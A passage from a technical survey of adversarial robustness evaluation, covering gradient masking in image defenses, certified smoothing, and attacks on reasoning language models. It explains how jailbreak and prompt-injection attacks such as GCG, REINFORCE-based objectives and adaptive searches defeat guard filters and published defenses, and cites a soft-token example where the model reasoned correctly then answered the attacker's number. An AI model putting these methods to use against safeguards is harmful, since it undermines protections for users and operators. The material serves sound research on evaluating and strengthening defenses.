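Some signs of a failing attack, such as a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, have been on evaluators' checklists since 2018. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. If measured accuracy rises by more than sampling noise, the attack at the larger budget missed adversarial examples that the attack at the smaller one found. A curve that stays almost flat while other models' curves drop is also suspicious.

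By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if its attack fails or if the classifier already gets the image wrong. This does no harm when the evaluator tests the same classifier. But in a transfer test, where the evaluator runs the output through a defended system, many of the "attacked" images are clean, which is easy to miss.

AutoAttack failed to fool SODEF's base model on 53.9% of the images, so more than half of the transferred images were unaltered. SODEF classified 60.9% of the transferred set correctly, an apparent gain of seven points. When Croce and colleagues transferred the highest-loss version of every image, including those that hadn't fooled the base model, accuracy fell to 52.2%. An image that almost fools the base model may fool the defended one. AutoAttack also stops once it has changed the label, so its successful images are close to the decision boundary, where a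 small adjustment by the defense can reverse the result.

Sometimes the ranking of the attacks reveals that an evaluation is flawed. For contrastive purification, AutoAttack appeared weaker than plain PGD because it returned some original inputs unchanged. In the original papers on this defense and AID-purifier, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones, even though an attacker who knows more can always use the simpler attack.

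Attack images computed on ATLD+'s own base model were less effective against the defense than images computed on a different adversarially trained network, which suggested that the base model was itself masking gradients. AutoPGD then reduced the base model's accuracy to 7.7%, compared with 65.40% under an earlier attack.

The absence of such signs is weak evidence, especially for randomized defenses. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that black-box attacks can be weak against randomized ensembles, including ones whose members mask gradients. Gradient and black-box attacks can then both fail, producing two high accuracy figures that appear to confirm each other.

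Mistakes in an attack can also make a defense look weaker than it is. In 2024, a group attacked a classifier that combines a network's internal signals from several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that the attack code allowed changes of up to 20 times the 8/255 limit. When changes stayed within the limit, the defense kept some robustness. The attackers fixed the bug and still concluded that the original robustness claims were too high. An evaluator can catch this kind of error by measuring the largest pixel change in each attacked image.

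### Planting an input that the attack should find

Warning signs appear only when a comparison happens to look odd. Zimmermann and colleagues propose a more direct check in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The evaluator builds a deliberately vulnerable version of the defense by planting a fooling input within the budget.

1. Take a test image, a set of images very close to it, and one or more images at the edge of the budget.
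2. Run all of them through the defense and the network, stopping before the network's last layer, and record the internal signals.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the test image and its close neighbours and a second label to the images at the edge.
4. Start the attack from the test image and see whether it reaches an input with the second label.
5. Repeat for many test images and record how often the attack succeeds.

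The test leaves the defense and nearly all of the network unchanged, so an attack that can't get useful gradients through the real system should have the same trouble in the test. An evaluator also has to check that random guessing rarely succeeds, or the test is too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses. For 11 of them, the original evaluation's attack failed the test, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defenses passed. An evaluator could have discovered the problem in those 11 cases without a better attack.

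Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because the planted inputs may be easier to find than the real ones, since a simple last layer separates them from their surroundings. The test also works only if the internal signals differ between the close images and the ones at the edge. If a purifier turns them all into the same image, no last layer can separate them, so no input can be planted. If its output varies randomly from run to run, the evaluator has to decide how many runs must give the second label before a planted input counts.

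### CLIPure and a missing derivative

CLIP, a network from OpenAI, turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify a picture, a program compares the picture's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the caption whose embedding points in the most similar direction. CLIP handles new sets of labels without further training, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0% at 8/255.

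CLIPure, a defense published in 2025, purifies an image's embedding instead of its pixels. It takes ten gradient steps to move the embedding in a direction more typical of ordinary images. One version, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model to estimate how typical an embedding is, and the other, CLIPure-Cos, measures its similarity to a caption with no object in it. Their reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.0% and 91.1%, respectively, compared with 75.7% for the best earlier defense tested. CLIPure-Cos took 1.14 times as long as CLIP alone.

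Each purification step already contains a gradient, so an attacker who wants the exact derivative of the step has to differentiate that gradient again. If $u$ is the embedding scaled to length one and $v(u)$ is the gradient of the typicality score, a step returns $u+30\,v(u)$, and its derivative is

$$I+30\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial u},$$

where $I$ is the identity. In PyTorch, the function that computes $v$ returns plain numbers unless the programmer turns on a setting called create_graph. CLIPure's designers had left it off. The attack software therefore treated $v(u)$ as a constant and left out the second term. With a step size of 30, that term can be much larger than the first, so the attacker got a gradient that largely ignored how the purifier would respond to a changed image.

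The published results contained signs of this. On a dataset of car photographs, CLIPure-Diff's robust accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.3% when the budget doubled from 2/255 to 4/255. The designers first attributed the rise to randomness, which could explain a change that small. But across 13 datasets, doubling the budget lowered CLIPure-Diff's average accuracy by only 0.7 points, while the averages for two adversarially trained versions of CLIP each fell by more than ten points.

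In a later version of the paper, the designers added an appendix that explains the error and gives new results. Square Attack, which doesn't depend on the setting, reduced CLIPure-Cos's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%. CLIPure-Diff kept 74.6%, well below the 88.0% under the white-box attack. Running Square Attack at the start would have exposed the problem in both variants. According to the appendix, BPDA reduced CLIPure-Diff's accuracy to 0.1%.

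The appendix also explains why CLIPure-Cos had done so well on unaltered images despite its very large steps. Each step pushes the embedding at right angles to its current direction, and the next step pushes it back. After ten steps, an even number, the embedding ends up near its original direction. If so, CLIPure-Cos should give nearly the same labels as CLIP, and the measured accuracies are consistent with this. Across the 13 datasets, average accuracy on unaltered images was 73.45% with the defense and 73.48% without it. Under Square Attack, it was 3.56% with the defense and 3.61% without. Like the anti-adversary, CLIPure-Cos seems to have kept the base model's decisions and changed only what the attacker could measure.

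The correction is inconsistent in places. The appendix says that both versions are fundamentally vulnerable to BPDA and white-box attacks, but its summary calls CLIPure-Diff "exceedingly robust". A table of BPDA results still lists 94.6% for CLIPure-Diff and 93.5% for CLIPure-Cos, and the abstract still gives 91.1%. The 0.1% figure appears in a single sentence that doesn't name the dataset or the attack's settings.

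A failed attack proves nothing about the margin, so the 0.1% overrides the 94.6% unless the attack that produced the lower figure was flawed, for example because it exceeded the budget.

According to the appendix's new comparison with other defenses, CLIPure-Diff is more than 15 times as robust under Square Attack as the two adversarially trained versions of CLIP. But in the comparison's table, these two models and CLIPure-Cos have the same accuracy on unaltered images, to two decimal places, on each of the 13 datasets. In the paper's earlier results, the three averaged 61.1%, 54.2% and 73.2%, respectively. The new test probably ran the same CLIP weights under different names, in which case it didn't measure the effect of adversarial training.

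*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* finds similar trouble in six other recent defenses for CLIP, all of which fail under basic adaptive attacks. Each defense computes a quantity that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images, and uses it to decide whether to keep or change the base model's answer. An attacker who knows this can search for images that fool the model and also give the quantity a normal value. In experiments on 13 datasets, the resulting attack greatly reduces the defenses' robustness without computing full gradients.

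### A margin that can be proved

All of these methods tighten an upper bound on the margin, but a security guarantee needs a lower bound, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. CLEVER estimates such a lower bound. Goodfellow objected that an estimate of a bound is not itself a bound, and showed that gradient masking can make CLEVER's estimate too high, just as it can make an attack overestimate the margin.

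Randomized smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies of an image, does provide a lower bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the base model gives the correct label on a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, then no change with a Euclidean length below

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it. For $p=0.5$ it is 0, and for $p=0.99$ it is about 2.33.

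The formula follows from the geometry of the noisy copies, which form a cloud around the image and move with it when the attacker shifts it. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, with every misclassified copy on the far side. Along the direction of the shift, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A share $p$ of the copies lies on the near side, so the boundary is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from the image. More than half of the copies still get the right label until the attacker has moved the cloud that far. Any other arrangement of mistakes requires a shift at least as long.

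An evaluator can't know $p$ exactly but can estimate it by sampling. Suppose the base model gives the correct label on all $n$ sampled copies. If the evaluator accepts a 0.001 chance of certifying too large a radius, $p$ can be taken to be at least $0.001^{1/n}$, which is about 0.933 for 100 samples. The table shows the resulting radius for $\sigma=0.25$, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The last column converts the radius to a limit per colour value on a CIFAR-10 picture, for an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the same amount.

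| Samples, all agreeing | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius | Per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.375 | 1.7/255 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 2.8/255 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 3.7/255 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 4.4/255 |

The certified radius grows with the number of samples, but the margin doesn't. $F$ is the smoothed classifier over all possible noise, so neither it nor its margin depends on how many copies the evaluator draws. Extra samples only certify more of the existing margin. If the true $p$ is 0.99, the formula gives a radius of 0.58, and no amount of sampling will certify more than that.

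The averaging created the margin. A base model that is right on 99.99% of the noisy copies may still have an input very close to the image that fools it, and an attacker who faces the base model alone can use that input. After smoothing, it is one of countless copies in the vote and can't decide the result. The added computation changes the function the attacker faces, and the proof doesn't depend on anyone's failure to find an attack.

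A deployed system takes a vote over a limited number of copies, so it only approximates the smoothed classifier. Near the certified radius, the correct label may have barely more than half of the votes, and the wrong label can win in a small sample. The standard procedure therefore returns no label when the vote is too close.

The guarantee is also limited to fairly small changes. With $\sigma=0.25$, certifying the Euclidean distance of 1.74 that corresponds to 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture would take about four trillion samples, all agreeing. More noise would allow larger radii with fewer samples, but it also hides more of the picture, so the base model makes more mistakes and $p$ falls.

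Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so the base model is usually trained on such images. Another option is to put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and smooth the two together. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and co-authors used a diffusion model to denoise each noisy copy in a single step. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5. That is a small budget for images of this size, roughly 0.3/255 per colour value if the attacker spreads the change evenly.

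The theorem holds for any base function, so a mistake by the denoiser can't invalidate the guarantee. A poor denoiser lowers $p$, which shrinks the certified radius. DiffPure classifies only one purified copy, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

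## Treating a reasoning language model as one function

A reasoning model usually samples its chain and its answer at random, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, separate the process into two stages. The model first generates the chain one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending only on the prompt and the chain so far. It then generates the answer, which depends on the prompt and the whole chain.

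Write $x$ for the prompt, $c$ for the chain and $y$ for the answer. The probability of an answer is a sum over every chain that could lead to it:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c).$$

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) defines the same sum, which describes the composed function, and distinguishes it from the probability that the base model gives $y$ when it answers without a chain.

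Suppose a model writes a careful reasoning chain 90% of the time and a careless one otherwise. Its answers are bad 1% of the time after a careful chain and 80% of the time after a careless one, so 8.9% are bad overall. An attacker who makes the careless chain appear 60% of the time raises that to 48.4%, without changing how the model answers after either chain. Another attacker might leave the chains alone and make the answers after careful chains worse. Testing the answer stage on fixed chains would miss the first attack, and inspecting only the chains would miss the second.

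### How far the comparison with images holds

The chain corresponds to the purifier, and token sampling corresponds to the random numbers in a randomized defense. But a purifier replaces the image, so the classifier never receives the original, while the answer stage of a reasoning model receives the full original prompt along with the chain.

The chain can also repeat the attacker's text. If a web page contains planted instructions, the model may restate them while working out whether to follow them, and the answer stage then receives them twice.

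The function's output has to include the chain if users can read it. Wu and colleagues point out that a secret in a readable chain has leaked even if the answer leaves it out. The chance of at least one such leak can only grow as the chain gets longer. The output also has to include any calls the model makes to outside tools while it reasons, because an attacker may use them to trigger a harmful action without affecting the answer.

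Text also makes gradients less useful, because a token can't change slightly the way a pixel value can change by 1/255. An attacker can still compute a gradient for the table of zeros and ones that encodes the prompt, but the gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used white-box attack, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then tries several hundred of them and keeps the best.

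Even with that, it isn't clear how much the gradient helps. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) replaced GCG's shortlist with random swaps, which worked about as well, and sometimes better, on a Qwen model. But Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found random swaps consistently worse on Llama 3 8B. A failed gradient attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

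A photograph of a frog has one correct label, but people can disagree about whether a reply to a dubious request is harmful. Researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, or a simple rule to decide. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that one common rule, checking how the reply begins, consistently overstated the attack's success compared with a judge that considered the reply's meaning. Judges also make mistakes. In the 2026 prompt-injection tests, the judge for one attack on Qwen3-4B flagged every successful attempt, but only 52.3% of the attempts it flagged had worked.

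*Position* (2025) argues that such problems have made research on attacks and defenses less rigorous than it was for images, partly because a general-purpose model has no single task to secure. The objection is weaker where anyone can check the outcome, such as the answer to a multiplication problem or an email that the model should not have sent.

### Attacker effort instead of a margin

For text, the closest equivalent of $\epsilon$ is a limit on how many tokens the attacker may add. Let $S_n$ be the set of all strings of up to $n$ tokens. The highest probability of a bad answer that the attacker can cause is

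$$P_n(x)=\max_{s\in S_n}\,p(\text{bad}\mid x,s).$$

This quantity can't fall as $n$ grows, and the smallest $n$ at which it reaches a threshold such as one half is a kind of margin. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ strings of length 20, so nobody can compute this margin. We have to use the attacker's effort (queries, generated tokens or optimisation steps) as a proxy.

A margin depends only on the function, while effort also depends on the attacker's method. For example, gradient masking can raise the effort without removing any fooling prompts. Effort is a fair substitute for a margin only if the evaluator takes the lowest effort across all available attacks, including ones designed for the defense, and even then a better attacker might need less.

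*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares the computation used by GCG steps and by sampling answers. By its count, one GCG step takes as much computation as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens. A standard run of 500 steps therefore takes as much as sampling about 46,000 answers, yet evaluators usually generate only one answer, at the end of the run.

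The table gives the success rate of GCG after 250 steps, first with one sampled answer per request and then with 50, where one harmful answer among the 50 counts as a success.

| Model | One answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after a harmful opening | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

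Of the first two models, Gemma is more robust if the attacker gets one answer but less robust if they get 50. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts a model's internal signals when its output turns harmful. If every request to the model trained this way had a 2% chance of success, at least one of 50 independent answers would succeed 64% of the time. The measured rate is 11%, so the successes must be concentrated in a small share of the requests.

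None of these four is a reasoning model. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before each answer uses roughly forty times as much compute per sample as one that writes 256 tokens in total. An attacker then needs more compute even if the probability of a bad answer stays the same, but serving every ordinary user also takes more compute.

### Aiming at one fixed reply

The usual attack on a language model chooses a target text in advance and searches for a prompt that makes it likely. For a reasoning model the target would be a chain $c^*$ and an answer $y^*$, and the attacker would maximise

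$$p(c^*\mid x)\,p(y^*\mid x,c^*).$$

This is one term of the sum for $p(y^*\mid x)$. No term is negative, so it is a lower bound on the probability of the answer, but it can be an extremely loose one. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely chains and gives the bad answer half the time after each. The bad answer is then 50% likely, but the probability of any particular chain followed by that answer is 0.0005. An evaluator who measured only the probability of the target chain and answer would think the attack had almost no effect.

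Raising the probability of the chosen pair of reasoning chain and bad answer can make the attack worse. Suppose a new prompt raises that probability from 0.05% to 5% but makes all the other chains lead to safe answers. The attacker's objective has improved a hundredfold, but the total probability of the bad answer has fallen from 50% to 5%.

Most attackers target only the opening words of a compliant reply, and the rest of the reply may still be harmless. Geisler and colleagues describe a GCG attack on Gemma 1.1 7B that made the target opening more than 60% likely. The model produced that opening but then completed the reply harmlessly.

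A fixed target text is harder to choose when the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about whether a request is safe. The paper's GCG attack tries to make the chain begin with a harmful reply, because targeting the answer after the chain would take too much computation. Sometimes the harmful text appeared in the chain, but the model still gave a safe answer.

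This resembles attacking a purifier without checking what the classifier does. About 69% of the attacked replies still had a properly ended chain, and 92.8% of those were safe. Of the replies without one, 83.8% were safe, so about 90% of all replies were safe. The paper acknowledges that more computation or a better target could produce a stronger attack.

The white-box attack also did worse than a black-box one, which is a familiar sign that it was failing. The paper also reports results for a comparison model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. This model stayed safe in about 82% of cases under GCG, the white-box attack, but in at most 74% under PAIR, a black-box attack in which a second language model revises the prompt according to the final answer. PAIR needs no access to the weights, but it targets the output of the whole function.

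An attacker who wants to affect the chain itself doesn't have this difficulty. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) optimises a ten-token suffix on two small reasoning models to make their chains longer, which wastes time and energy. It then tests the suffix on larger models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

### Aiming at any bad answer

The alternative is to give every possible answer a score $r(y)$ and maximise its expected value:

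$$J(x)=\sum_{c,y}p(c,y\mid x)\,r(y).$$

If $r$ is 1 for a bad answer and 0 otherwise, $J$ is the total probability of a bad answer across all reasoning chains. In the example with 1,000 chains, $J$ is 0.5.

The attacker can't differentiate through a token that the model has drawn at random, but can differentiate the probability of drawing it. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, and substituting this into the sum gives

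$$\nabla J=\sum_{c,y}r(y)\,\nabla p(c,y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log p(c,y\mid x)\big].$$

Researchers call this the score-function gradient, or REINFORCE. The attacker samples chains and answers, computes how each one's log-probability depends on the prompt, and weights each result by its score. The attacker doesn't need to differentiate the judge, because the judge only supplies $r$.

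The logarithm splits into two parts:

$$\log p(c,y\mid x)=\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(y\mid x,c).$$

The first part accounts for how the prompt affects which chains appear, and the second for how it affects the answer after each chain. An attacker who sampled some chains, held them fixed and averaged the answer's gradient over them, as in a simple use of EOT, would leave out the first part. In the example with careful and careless chains, that attacker would never learn to make the careless chain more common.

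With only a few samples, the estimate is noisy. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every score reduces the noise without changing the estimate's average, because probabilities add up to 1, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p]=0$. Geisler and colleagues use the mean score of the other samples as the baseline. If one of four answers is bad, it gets a weight of 1 and the other three get −1/3 each, so the attack moves towards the bad answer and away from the safe ones.

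If all four answers are safe, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing. This is normal at the start of an attack on a well-trained model. If each answer has a 0.001 probability of being bad, four samples include a bad one only 0.4% of the time.

Geisler and colleagues get around this by choosing most of the samples. They use up to four replies: the usual fixed target, one random sample, the model's most likely reply, and a harmful reply from earlier in the attack once there is one. A small constant in the baseline stops the weights from all being zero. The resulting gradient estimate is biased. On Llama 3 8B, adding the random sample to the fixed target made almost no difference. Adding the earlier harmful reply raised the success rate from 34% to 56%, and adding the most likely reply raised it to 73%.

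They tested the method on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and used a judge model for scoring. They added the method to two existing attacks, GCG and a version of PGD for text, and left the other settings unchanged. The table compares the success rates.

| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, expected reward | PGD, fixed target | PGD, expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
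| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The expected-reward objective did better in all ten comparisons. The attacker's weaker objective had therefore made most of these models look considerably more robust than they were, just as the attacker's gradient had made PixelDefend look robust.

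On Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 23%. The paper's abstract gives 50%, but that figure isn't comparable with the 2% because it covers only requests on which an attack on the undefended model had already worked, and the new attack started from the harmful replies that earlier attack had produced.

These rates also don't measure $J$ directly. Geisler and colleagues judged only the most likely reply to each attacked prompt, so a prompt that produces a harmful reply 30% of the time may count as a failed attack.

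Beyer and colleagues estimate that one step of the new GCG attack takes as much computation as sampling 392 answers, more than four times as much as a step of ordinary GCG. The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. Geisler and colleagues gave ordinary GCG ten times its usual number of steps on 50 requests, and their own attacks still did better on Llama 3 8B at most running times.

None of the models in the study was a reasoning model. The attack cuts replies off at 128 tokens while it searches, so with a reasoning model the judge would often receive part of a chain of thought and no answer. In principle the method would still work if the attacker sampled complete chains, but each step would take far more computation.

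### Filters and guard models

Developers often put other components around a model. A paraphraser rewrites the prompt to try to disrupt an attack, an input filter rejects suspicious prompts, and an output filter checks the answer before the user receives it. The filters may be language models themselves, in which case developers call them guard models.

All of these belong in the function. Let $q(x'\mid x)$ be the probability that the paraphraser turns $x$ into $x'$, let $a(x')$ be the probability that the input filter accepts $x'$, and let $b(x',y)$ be the probability that the output filter accepts the answer. A bad answer gets through with probability

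$$\sum_{x'}q(x'\mid x)\,a(x')\sum_{y\ \text{bad}}p(y\mid x')\,b(x',y),$$

where $p(y\mid x')$ is again a sum over chains. *Language Model Cascades* (2022) gives a general way to write such combinations, as a single probabilistic program whose variables are pieces of text. The paper notes that exact calculations with such variables are difficult, but an attacker doesn't need them. They can run the whole system and set the reward to 1 only when a bad answer comes out at the end.

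Testing each component separately can greatly overstate how secure the system is. Suppose an input filter misses 1% of attack prompts and the model behind it answers 1% of attack prompts badly. If the failures were independent, only one attack in 10,000 would get through. But the attacker chooses the prompt and needs to find only one on which both components fail.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline with input and output filters that reduced the success rate of earlier attacks to 0% on a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. A black-box attack designed in stages for the pipeline succeeded 71% of the time. An attack developed without any access to the target pipeline and then transferred to it succeeded 33% of the time.

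### Twelve defenses tested again

In the largest re-examination of this kind, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Most of their evaluations had used a fixed list of old attack prompts or a generic attack with little computation.

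Nasr and colleagues used attacks that propose a text, score the system's response and use the score to revise the text. In one version, a language model suggests the revisions. In another, reinforcement learning also updates that model's weights during the attack. They consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly. The table gives the results of their automated attacks.

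| Kind of defense | Defense | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
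| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

The benchmark's own fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defenses, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The rows aren't a ranking of the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one with a different procedure.

Knowing the whole function can make an attack more successful. The defense MELON, for example, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool calls. An attack that ignored the second run succeeded 76% of the time, while one that accounted for it succeeded 95% of the time.

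Against circuit breakers, GCG with a fixed target succeeded 2% of the time, the expected-reward version 23%, and the attack with reinforcement learning 100%. The setups differed, and the reinforcement learning attack could write whole passages, while GCG was limited to 20 tokens.

Attackers may be able to exceed even the highest automated success rates. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

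A defender could object that these tests ignore how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computation, because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. Their attack on the filters also received the filter's confidence score, which a real service could hide. But hiding the score didn't stop the human participants, who produced 123 successful injections under the strictest conditions. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attackers, but argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day.

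One attacked system placed Google's Model Armor filter around Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers. The search targeted the combined output of the filter, the reasoning chain and the answer stage, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. An evaluator would have to repeat the attack on the same model with different amounts of reasoning to find out how much protection the chain gave.

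## What experiments show about longer reasoning

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, requesting different amounts of reasoning while leaving the weights unchanged. On tasks with a clear right answer, most of their attacks stopped working as the models reasoned for longer. Later experiments with other models and attacks have given much less consistent results.

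### Attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini

Many of the tests used arithmetic and other maths problems. Each prompt included an instruction to ignore a marked span, which the attacker could fill with any text. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, or the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Comparing the model's answer with the target number shows whether the attack worked, so these tests don't depend on a judge's opinion.

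In the many-shot attack, the attacker fills the span with worked examples that all end in the kind of answer the attacker wants. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned longer. When the goal was seven times the correct answer, though, the attack failed at the lowest compute, worked at slightly higher compute and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needs a certain amount of computation before it can follow the attacker's pattern.

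The experiments also used an automated attacker, a small reasoning model that writes an attack, gets feedback on how the target responded and tries again, up to 25 times. Success again fell as the target used more computation, but the plots are harder to interpret because they show the target's computation over a whole series of attempts, and a series ends at the first success. If the plots show a running total, a quick success uses little computation and 25 failures use a lot, so success would appear to fall with computation even if reasoning gave no protection. Twenty-five attempts is also a small number for an attacker who can automate the search.

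In another test, the model received a question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output a certain word. Longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. But the planted instructions were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who adapts.

The results were different for harmful requests. The automated attacker received a request from the StrongREJECT benchmark and had to extract information relevant to it. It succeeded within a few attempts at every compute level, usually by dropping the harmful intent and asking a general question on the same subject. The grader compared the reply with the original request and counted a success, although answering the new question may not have broken any policy. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute these successes to the mismatch between grader and policy, not to a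 lack of robustness. If they are right, we can't learn from this test whether reasoning helps.

Robustness rose almost steadily with compute on a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks applied to 60 harmful requests. The score covered only the worst tenth of the replies to each request, so a few effective jailbreaks were enough to lower it. Because the jailbreaks were already known, the test didn't measure resistance to new attacks.

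Longer reasoning doesn't by itself protect a model. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on cases with reasoning of median length. In some of those longest cases, the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. A confusing prompt can cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer, so a fair comparison keeps the prompts the same and changes the requested amount of reasoning. An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. One prompt written to do this worked well against o1-mini but much less well against o1-preview.

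### Human attackers at five compute levels

In the paper's fairest comparison, forty red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) tried to get o1-preview to break its rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. They attacked it at five compute levels without knowing which level they faced. At each level they collected 20 prompts that worked and counted the attempts this took. Zaremba and colleagues then tested each level with the 80 prompts collected at the other four.

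| Measure | Level 1 (lowest compute) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest compute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The model stayed the same, and the attackers could adapt to each level and attacked the complete system from prompt to answer. Rotating the testers across levels kept the effort roughly equal. The averages are rough because each level had only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the standard error would be about 2.3 attempts at the lowest level and 4.9 at the highest. The difference between the lowest level's average of 11.0 attempts and the highest level's 22.6 is therefore probably real, but the three middle levels are indistinguishable. For transferred prompts, nearly all of the benefit came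 by level 3.

Doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs is a modest gain for the defense. The attacker's success rate falls from about 9% (one in 11 attempts) at the lowest reasoning level to about 4% (one in 22.6) at the highest. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once 99% of the time at the lowest level and 90% at the highest.

### Optimising input vectors against sampled chains

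Zaremba and colleagues also built a white-box attack that uses soft tokens. A language model converts each token into an embedding, and a soft token is an embedding that the attacker sets directly, so it needn't correspond to any word. The attacker can adjust it in small steps by gradient descent, which isn't possible with real tokens. Ordinary users can't submit soft tokens, but the possible soft tokens include every real one, so the best soft-token attack is at least as strong as the best text attack of the same length.

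The attack works as follows.

1. Split a set of maths problems into a training set and a test set.
2. Sample the model's responses to the training problems at several compute levels and keep the reasoning chains.
3. Adjust the soft tokens to make each kept chain, followed by the attacker's answer, as probable as possible.
4. Insert the finished soft tokens into the test problems, let the model write new chains, and count how often it gives the attacker's answer.

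Step 4 runs the complete function, so any success is real. A failure is weaker evidence that no attack exists, because the objective in step 3 rewards one fixed chain per problem, which is only one term in the total probability of the attacker's answer. The kept chains come from the model's own responses, and most of them presumably work out the correct answer. The objective therefore favours soft tokens that leave correct reasoning in place and change only the last step over those that lead the model to reason its way to the wrong answer, which may be the easiest attack.

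In one published example, with a single soft token in the prompt, the model solved an algebra problem correctly, got 259, noted that it should ignore the marked text, and then answered 42. Someone who inspected only the reasoning chain would have found nothing wrong.

The attacker's objective may also get worse as the reasoning gets longer, because a chain of 2,000 tokens adds 2,000 terms to the loss, while the answer adds one or two. If so, some of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning comes from a weaker attack. A full end-to-end attack would use the expected-reward objective and sample new chains throughout.

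When the optimisation left the soft tokens unrestricted, they grew to more than 1,000 times the size of normal embeddings, and adding a few of them soon brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. Zaremba and colleagues therefore also ran a version that repeatedly shrank the soft tokens to normal size. Training this version was somewhat unstable, and they were less confident that the attack was as strong as it could be.

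Longer reasoning helped in nearly all of the maths tasks. On multiplication problems, it lowered the success rate of the restricted attack, but attacks with enough soft tokens were still quite effective at the compute levels tested. So inputs that fooled the model still existed, but reasoning raised the number of soft tokens the attacker needed. The experiment can't show by how much, since a better attack might need fewer.

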